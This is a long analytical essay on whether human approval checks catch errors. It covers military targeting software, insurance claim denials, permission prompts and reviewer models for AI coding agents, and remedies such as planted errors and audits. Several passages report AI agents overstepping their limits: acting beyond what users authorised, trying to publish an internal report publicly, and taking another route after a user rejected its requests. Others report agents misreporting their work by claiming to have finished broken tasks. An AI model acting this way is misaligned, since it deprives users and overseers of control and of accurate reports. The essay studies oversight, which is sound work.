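| What the reviewer saw | A name and a voice | For the school, apparently an outdated record | A batch of claims without patient files |
| Who bore the error | The man, his family and his neighbours | Pupils, teachers and parents | The patient who got the bill |
| Appeal | None | None | Yes, but Cigna expected only 5% to use it |

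Cigna's doctors worked faster than B. and handled far more cases, using software that only compared codes. So approvals that take seconds do not require AI. They can arise wherever an organisation needs a person's signature but does not want to pay for their judgement. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, a pressure similar to that on an officer whose superiors shout for more targets.

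Mistaken strikes also happen without AI. Lawfare compares Minab with an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. It argues that the problem lies in how the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not AI is involved.

In all three cases, the reviewer apparently lacked information that could have changed his mind. The bone pain was in the patient's file, the school was in recent satellite images, and a call in which a baker talks about his bakery would have been in the raw intelligence. The harm from the mistakes also fell on other people. An appeal can make the organisation bear some of the consequences, but a patient can appeal only because he receives a letter and is alive to answer it, while a man in Gaza isn't told that he is on a list.

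When an organisation decides that a case isn't worth a careful look, it still has to decide what happens to it. At Cigna and in the Israeli army, that choice didn't depend on how the software worked. Cigna once paid small claims by default and later refused them by default. The Israeli source who thought junior militants weren't worth an officer's time could have concluded that the army should leave the doubtful ones alone, but by the officers' account, the army bombed them.

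AI extends this kind of approval to work for which nobody could write a simple rule. PXDX could refuse only combinations that Cigna had left off its list, so anyone who obtained the list could see why it had refused a claim and argue that the list was wrong. A learned score may combine hundreds of small clues from a person's phone and contacts, which leaves a reviewer no single rule to dispute. Such scores also let an army look for suspects its analysts did not know about.

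Software can now also read images and documents, which used to take many people. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* identifies the scale and pace of the strikes on Iran as the new element. More people might not have saved the school, since analysts without Maven had failed for years to correct the record. But when 20 people do the work of 2,000, fewer of them are likely to know a particular town or remember a colleague's note.

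Capable software also makes it easier to assume that somebody has already done the checking. No doctor at Cigna could have thought that a list of codes took account of a patient's symptoms. Maven handles satellite images and intelligence reports, so staff could much more easily assume that it would detect an old record. Since the changes, they have better reason to rely on its warnings, but they would still need to know how often it misses a school before treating the absence of a warning as a check.

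## Human approval of actions by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running programs or sending messages. Programmers who work with agents may have to decide on dozens or hundreds of requests a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared with the dozens of names a day that B. checked. A mistake usually does far less harm than it did in Gaza. But the companies that make agents can count the requests, and researchers can plant harmful ones, so we know much more about how people handle these approvals than about how officers checked Lavender's names.

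### What a permission prompt shows

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in a website. The agent reads some files, works out that it needs to run a command, and shows the programmer the command for approval. If the programmer approves, the agent runs the command and uses the result to continue. If the programmer refuses, the agent usually looks for another way. An office agent can ask for approval in the same way before it sends an email or buys a plane ticket.

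When Anthropic wrote *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users could also set a standing rule to allow certain commands, or turn the prompts off.

The approval prompt may reveal very little. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which describes the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that simply runs a file called script.py. Whether the command is safe depends on what is in the file. A user who reads only the command is in much the same position as an officer who sees a name and a high score, except that the user can open the file.

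Checking the finished code does not make up for a careless approval, because some actions leave no trace in the code. An agent that reads a file of passwords may produce the same website as one that does not. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

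### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic had earlier found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it published a figure of 97%. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine.

If most requests are safe, a high approval rate is what we should expect from careful users too. Here are two imaginary users who each receive 2,000 requests, of which 95% are harmless and 100 are harmful:

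| User | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 1,894 | 6 | 95% | 94% |
| Rejects one in 20 without reading | 1,805 | 95 | 95% | 5% |

The approval rate does set a limit on how well people can be doing:

highest possible catch rate = share of requests rejected ÷ share of requests that are harmful

If users reject 3% of requests and 1% are harmful, they could be catching every harmful one. If 6% are harmful, they are catching at most half. So we can learn little from the 97% approval rate unless we know what share of real requests is harmful.

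Anthropic compares the prompts with the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. Users are clearly willing to say no, but a plan gives them more reasons to do so. A programmer may reject a safe plan because he prefers another design, but he seldom has any reason to refuse a command that runs the tests.

Many people avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. The approval rate doesn't include harmful actions in those sessions, because nobody was asked to approve them.

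For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One developer, describing in an interview how the agent kept asking for similar permissions, said, "So after that, I stopped caring". People probably overstate their care in surveys. But 76.6% also said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Skimming the rest is sensible if they do notice the dangerous ones.

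### How often people catch a harmful request

Anthropic tested human approval of AI agents' actions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before it appeared may have been clicking faster from the start.

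The testers were not working on their own projects, and people who could lose their own files have more reason to check the commands. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in a low catch rate. Developers in their ordinary work may well catch more dangerous commands, but even if they caught three times as many, about six in ten would still run.

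People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones.

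Some of those approvals were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't asked for but may have welcomed. Excluding that request raises the catch rate to 68%. Yan's participants also had an easier job than Anthropic's testers, since they read plain descriptions of each action, made only 18 decisions and weren't trying to finish a task at the same time. They approved about 73% of all requests, well below the 97% in Claude Code, partly because more than a third of the requests should have been refused.

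Asking less often did not make people more careful. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and participants reviewed the other ten. They approved 46% of the excessive actions. A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. A day of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts might help more in a session with hundreds.

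### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users seem to stop approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users in about 9%.

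Anthropic concludes that these users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. They let it work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a law requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer.

There is a good case for watching, because some mistakes show up only across many steps. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had asked an agent to change one project, and it also changed others in the same workspace. Each edit might have looked harmless in an approval prompt. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

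Like the approval rate, however, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people missed. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and few of the listed reasons involved danger. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often just because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, pointing out that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

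In a survey, Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers made up for giving their agents more autonomy by watching them more closely. Those who gave more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others did.

Experience with agents did not help in a laboratory test either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the basic checks, and the programmers fixed only 28 of these 71. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

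People who often delegated work to agents found no more of these faults than people who rarely did. Skill in Python, the language used in the tasks, made more difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing the material seems to protect people better than being used to the tool, as with the radiologists who received wrong suggestions.

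An obvious failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed half of the silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that trust can return quickly once the agent does good work.

Watching an agent also takes effort. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents that operate a screen, oversight led to better results, mainly because people stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. But they had to look back and forth between its written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that oversight gradually weakens the overseer, because people who seldom do the work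 themselves lose the skills they need to judge it. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation and other uses of AI, so how fast this happens with agents is still uncertain.

Errors can be hard to trace when people review an agent's work at the end. In a small study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people each completed five tasks with an agent. In three of the 40 trials, the participant saw that the result was wrong but could not find the step where the first error occurred.

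The biggest limit on watching is time. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the very longest run for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Even someone watching may be too late, because a command can delete a database before the user has finished reading it. Watching therefore suits mistakes that build up slowly, while an irreversible action needs a check before it runs. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents take are irreversible. If software could reliably identify these, it would have to ask for approval of one action in 125.

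Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they combined several methods, setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. The argument between approving and watching is about how to divide limited attention among these methods.

### When another model approves

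In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A second model now makes most of the decisions users used to make. Read-only actions, such as opening a file, and edits inside the project go ahead without review. The second model judges the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions again.

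Anthropic shows this reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. OpenAI also gives the decision to a separate model, reasoning that the working agent is optimised to finish the task and so is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. Cursor's reviewer can open files to check what a script does before the script runs.

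In the experiment with the paid testers, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had approved or rejected. The overlap is just as interesting:

| | Testers rejected | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 |

The model missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If both had reviewed every command, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. So people who read as quickly as these testers would add almost nothing as a second check, because the model would already have blocked nearly everything they notice.

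The reviewer model does less well on agents' real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had tried to do something its user had not authorised, and an earlier version of the reviewer let 17% through. In those it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. One user, for instance, had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change but had not given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks each action by hand, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

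The same version also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. At these rates, the model would block about eight of the dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be false alarms. If every block led to a prompt, users would soon learn that most warnings were mistaken. This is a good reason to let the agent try something else before prompting the user. Cursor does this too. Gomes and McPeak report that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted.

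Anthropic also has data from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. If so, the difference would be weak evidence about the reviewer.

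A model can thus take over catching errors, and may do it better than a tired person. But it can't account for what the user knows but hasn't typed, such as that a colleague still needs the old files. It also can't be held responsible for the result. If auto mode lets a harmful command through, responsibility still has to fall on the user, the employer or the company that built the reviewer, and the user may never have seen the command.

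### When one person supervises many agents

The arithmetic of Lavender's list also applies to a person in charge of several agents. If ten agents each ask for permission every two minutes, a request arrives every 12 seconds on average. The user must spend part of that time remembering what each agent is supposed to be doing. Even with the tools of 2026, 58% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

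Agents can also start other agents, which makes the work harder to follow. A developer told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what these subagents are doing or what instructions they have. A user can approve the overall plan instead, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who does this cannot catch an error in the details of a later command.

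An instruction can also seem to gain authority as agents pass it on. Suppose a user asks for a tidier project, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete 30 old versions of the code. A reviewer will find that the subagent's commands match its instructions exactly. The mistake is in the instructions, which the user never gave. (An officer planning a strike in Gaza would have inherited a wrong identification in the same way.) Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and checks the subagent's actions when the subagent reports back.

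### What carries over from Lavender

Volume and haste shorten the check in both cases. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that when he had three hours to deliver something, he read nothing and shipped the result if it worked. Users also come to trust an agent because of its average performance, much as the officers relied on the 90%. A user who has approved 500 harmless commands has learned that most are harmless, but the next one may come from an unusual situation. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Such errors are likely to cluster where something has just gone wrong, as Lavender's reportedly clustered around phones that had changed hands.

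Approving an agent's action is very different from approving a strike, which nobody can undo. Users can undo most of what an agent does, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file, so it is reasonable to let many actions through with little or no review. But users can only undo mistakes they notice, and they can't take back a password an agent has published.

Users also mostly set their own pace, because a prompt can wait, whereas a target might leave the house. They know what they asked the agent to do and can check its request for approval against that, while B. knew almost nothing about the men on his list. Users also bear the loss themselves if an agent deletes their work.

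That last difference disappears when the agent handles other people's money, data or safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. The reason is not clear from the survey. They may use agents more or rely on later tests, but higher stakes for other people did not by themselves make approvals more careful.

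The user of an agent is worse off than Lavender's reviewers in one respect. Unlike a score, an agent can present a case for its own actions, because it writes the command, the explanation beside it and the report afterwards. This can mislead people even if the agent has no intention to deceive. In the same survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning an agent displays does not always reflect what led to its actions, yet the user may be checking the agent's work against the agent's own account of it.

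Rejecting an agent's request may also fail to stop the action. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and took another route, and he could not tell whether that route respected the limits he had tried to set. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether a rejection blocks every path to the same result. If it doesn't, a user can reject every harmful request they see and still not prevent the harm.

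## Ways to keep an approval from becoming a formality

An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch mistakes can change how many cases they get, what they see and what happens when they are wrong. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly in medicine and online experiments, with mixed results. Managers cannot tell whether a change works in their own organisation unless they know what share of errors their reviewers catch. The most direct way to measure this is to plant errors among the real cases.

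### Planting known errors

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Very few bags contain a weapon, so a screener could watch X-ray images for months without seeing one. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. After the screener decides, the software shows whether a picture was planted. The airport learns how many planted threats he catches, and he gets practice with threats he would otherwise rarely see.

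Planting errors for reviewers to find could also improve their checking, which may matter as much as measuring it. People are bad at finding rare things, and planting errors makes errors less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A later experiment found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

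Suppose a supervisor plants 50 wrong nominations in a reviewer's ordinary work over several weeks, and the reviewer rejects three, a catch rate of 6%. Fifty is a small sample, so his true rate could be from about 1% to 17%, but it is well below half. The supervisor should also check how often the reviewer rejects the other nominations. If he rejects 6% of those too, he is probably not telling right names from wrong ones.

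At half an hour per file, reviewing 50 planted cases takes 25 hours. Making them realistic is harder. If all 50 were women, B.'s check for a man's voice would catch nearly all of them, so the set would have to include men who had inherited a militant's phone. The supervisor must also ensure that no planted name goes any further. An airport can delete a picture of a gun, but an army that planted real civilians in a target list could kill them if its software failed to remove them in time. It would be safer to use invented people with no real address.

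Reviewers who score well on planted errors may still miss errors of other kinds. American airports had for years tested screeners by projecting images of fake threats onto their X-ray screens. Yet in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including passenger searches, so the people watching the X-ray screens were responsible for only some of these failures.

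### Limits on caseload and minimum times

A cap on the number of nominations per reviewer protects the time for each one. At half an hour per name, a reviewer can check 20 in a ten-hour shift. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases (relayed by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in it, which may be another reason for a cap.

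US federal rules limit how many slides a laboratory worker can examine for signs of cervical cancer. The maximum is 100 in 24 hours, and examining that many must take at least eight hours, an average of almost five minutes each. Supervisors must set a lower limit for anyone who can't stay accurate at that pace. The rule shows that a cap is practical in a high-volume job, but not that workers stay equally attentive through all 100 slides.

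The main drawback of capping how many cases each reviewer may take is that some cases go unreviewed. If a system makes 1,000 nominations a day and 20 reviewers may each take 20, then 600 nominations a day get no review. Under approval-based oversight, these should remain unapproved, and commanders who want them approved must find more reviewers or choose which nominations to prioritise. If the organisation approves them automatically instead, the cap makes things worse.

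A minimum review time is meant to stop people from approving without checking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested a delay and two similar measures. The researchers asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants waited 30 seconds for its suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to answer before they saw it. Taken together, these three designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than designs that showed a suggestion and an explanation at once. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the benefit was larger among those who enjoy demanding thinking. A manager who introduces such a delay should therefore expect complaints and the least improvement among the reviewers who most need it.

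A delay only helps if the reviewer has something useful to examine, which B. did not have. Requiring some work would be better than requiring time. For example, the reviewer might have to open the intercepts and write down one piece of evidence that did not come from the score. Records of what he opened would show whether he had done it. People who supervise AI agents could reserve this requirement for the few irreversible actions.

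### Evidence before the recommendation

Reviewers who have already seen the machine's recommendation tend to look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to show them the file first and reveal the recommendation only after they have recorded a provisional answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings took no longer and agreed with the findings less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The method made them more independent, which is an advantage only if their own judgement is good, since a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI may hold on to his own mistakes.

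This method would be difficult to use on a list like Lavender's. An officer who receives a name already knows that the machine selected it, even if he can't see the score. To hide the recommendation, the army would have to mix in files on ordinary residents with low scores, so that he couldn't assume the machine had recommended someone just because their file was in the queue. If half the files were low-scoring ones, the work would double and intelligence officers would be reading about many more civilians. The reviewing officer would also need to be able to answer "I can't tell", and the army would have to treat that answer as a rejection.

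Explaining the machine's reasoning to the people who check it can backfire. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a computer model. Some saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. They were also no better at following the model when it was right.

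The explanations that reduced overreliance in the research mentioned earlier were different, because they made the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. An explanation that a man "often changed phones and shares a group with a known militant" shows why his score is high, but it doesn't help an officer discover that the phone now belongs to the man's brother. A more useful screen would list any evidence against approval, such as a new overnight address or an unfamiliar voice on the last three calls.

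### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is most useful when they have information the first one lacked, but a second review doubles the work. If each review took half an hour, checking Lavender's 37,000 names within 35 days would take 106 people instead of 53.

Mammography screening offers a less labour-intensive arrangement. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every image. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) compared this practice with one in which an AI system first estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. Among about 80,000 women, divided equally between the two methods, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

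The radiologists in the AI group could also see what the software had marked, so we can't say how much of the benefit came from how the trial assigned second readings. But the trial does show that an organisation can stop reviewing every case twice without finding fewer cancers, if it knows which cases need a second review. If analysts gave a second half-hour to the most doubtful fifth of Lavender's names, the army would need about 63 people.

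The doubtful fifth would have been hard to find. Lavender's score would not have identified it, because someone using a militant's old phone might score very highly. The army would have needed a separate measure of doubt, based on the kinds of mistakes found in earlier checks.

### Audits of random samples

An auditor thoroughly examines a random sample of approved cases, with more time for each than the original reviewer had. This estimates how many mistakes remain after review, whereas planted errors measure how well reviewers catch them.

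It is tempting to read too much into an audit that finds nothing. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves reasonably possible, we look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Even if an audit of 100 approvals finds no errors, about 3% of the organisation's approvals could still be wrong. At that error rate, about one audit of this size in 20 would find no errors.

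| Cases checked, no errors found | The true error rate could still be | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,100 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 440 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 220 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 110 |

Auditing 500 cases at half an hour each takes 250 hours. These limits assume that the auditor recognises every error. If he recognises only half of them, each limit doubles, so the true error rate could be as high as about 6% even if he finds no errors in 100 cases.

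The number of approvals an audit checks matters more than the percentage. An organisation that audits 10% of 10,000 approvals checks 1,000 cases and learns a great deal about its error rate. With only 100 approvals, the same 10% would be ten cases, and even if all ten were correct, as many as a quarter of the approvals could be wrong.

An audit should focus on decisions that nobody would otherwise look at again. American laboratory rules require someone to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical slides that the first worker called normal, some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk. A woman whose slide looks suspicious will have more tests anyway, but a woman wrongly told that her slide is normal may not come back for years. For air strikes, the decisions to audit are the approvals, and the audit must happen before the bomb falls to help the people whose cases are sampled.

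### Authority to stop the flow

A reviewer who finds five wrong names in a morning can reject them, but if the threshold or the data caused the errors, the next hundred names will be just as bad. Someone needs the authority to stop the whole list until engineers find the cause. The official quoted by Ynet said that every officer can halt a strike, which is a narrower power.

It helps to decide in advance how many errors will halt the use of a list, because calling a halt is hard while commanders are asking for more targets. The rule has to allow for chance. Suppose an army can accept a list on which 1% of the names are wrong. If it stops whenever an audit of 100 names finds at least one error, it will halt an acceptable list 63% of the time, and officers will soon ignore the rule. If it stops at four or more errors, it will halt an acceptable list in about 2% of audits and a list with 10%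 wrong names in 99% of them.

The person with this authority also has to be able to use it without being punished, so an officer whose superiors judge him by the number of targets is a poor choice.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying several of these remedies at once, in a setting where a mistake usually does little damage. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 the state let software from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them each day afterwards. In the third, doctors check a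 weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The state's own description, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, is stricter at the start and looser at the end. Two independent doctors approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits of at least 10% in the last. To advance, the software must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that requires it to hand the patient to a person. After a severe adverse event, doctors go back to reviewing everything.

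Loosening review in this way makes sense because doctors check the system most closely when they know least about it, and they don't spend years approving routine creams until they stop reading. The office also requires pilots to advance on evidence rather than on a schedule. But agreement rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure how often doctors approve the software's prescriptions, not how many of its errors they catch. Suppose the software gets ten of its first 100 prescriptions wrong. Two careful doctors would reject those ten, so agreement would be 90% and the pilot would stop. If the doctors approved everything without reading it, agreement would be 100% and the pilot would advance.

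The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. In a separate pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and then more than 99% over the next 1,000. The higher bar would make careless approval even more useful to Legion Health. Utah could easily fix this by having doctors write down their own prescription before seeing the software's, or by planting some wrong prescriptions among the software's.

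The sample sizes also limit what the state can learn. If no serious error turns up in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for creams, since the pilot excludes pills, severe acne, minors and pregnant women, but it would be far too high for something irreversible. The office says it is less willing to run a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

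Utah has already corrected one problem with averages. A third pilot, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 medications. At first it could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications must reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, a good record on common drugs could have led to lighter review of rarer ones that doctors had hardly checked, much as Lavender's 90% accuracy figure was applied to phones that had changed hands.

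In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending that earlier programme immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board first. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, but review by a doctor who signs everything is continuous in name only, so the objection is strongest where doctors would catch errors. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new pilots with the office.

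Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, even if no doctor saw it beforehand. That alone would make the doctor easy to blame. But patients can still sue, and the companies must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves, so the business that gains from faster approvals also pays for some of the mistakes.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, which companies must design so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

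This requirement concerns what the overseer is able to do, beyond somebody being present. The article doesn't set a minimum time for each review or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. It also does not yet apply to these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Lavender even after that date.

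The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing of the weapons, which is a step towards proving that they can. But it does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, and it covers weapon systems, whereas Lavender and Maven only inform the people who choose targets.

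Kahn and colleagues cite a declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It also covers decision-support systems, and calls for states to train those who approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. They also quote a draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" that bias. An army would have to measure the bias to detect it, and planting errors would be a natural way to do so.

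The agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026 is the vaguest. The only detailed account comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be "involved in any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Under the second wording, a president could approve a bombing campaign and let software pick every target. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

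| Rule | Does it cover software that nominates military targets? | What it asks of the person | Must anyone show that the person catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | No | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | No set standard |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | "Appropriate" judgement | Testing of the weapon, but no catch rate |
| Declaration on military AI | Yes, but it is not binding | Training | No |
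| Trump and Xi, as Bessent describes it | Apparently | Involvement | No |

B.'s 20-second check would satisfy the agreement between Trump and Xi, since he was involved. It would fit badly with Article 14, if that applied, because he could hardly interpret a score without seeing what it was based on. Article 14 and the directive also deal largely with design, but *Stop Saying "AI"* argues that whether a system's use is acceptable usually depends far more on the context and limits of that use. Even if engineers gave an officer a stop button and a full display of the evidence, his commander could still tell him to treat the list as an order.

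### Whether a weak check is better than none

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and compared the oversight they require with research on how people behave. He concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and make flawed systems look legitimate. They also let the agencies and companies behind a system blame its mistakes on the person assigned to oversee it.

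The natural reply is that an imperfect check is better than none. If 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, he spares 200 people. Removing him because he missed the other 800 would be perverse. Green himself does not argue for simply removing human oversight.

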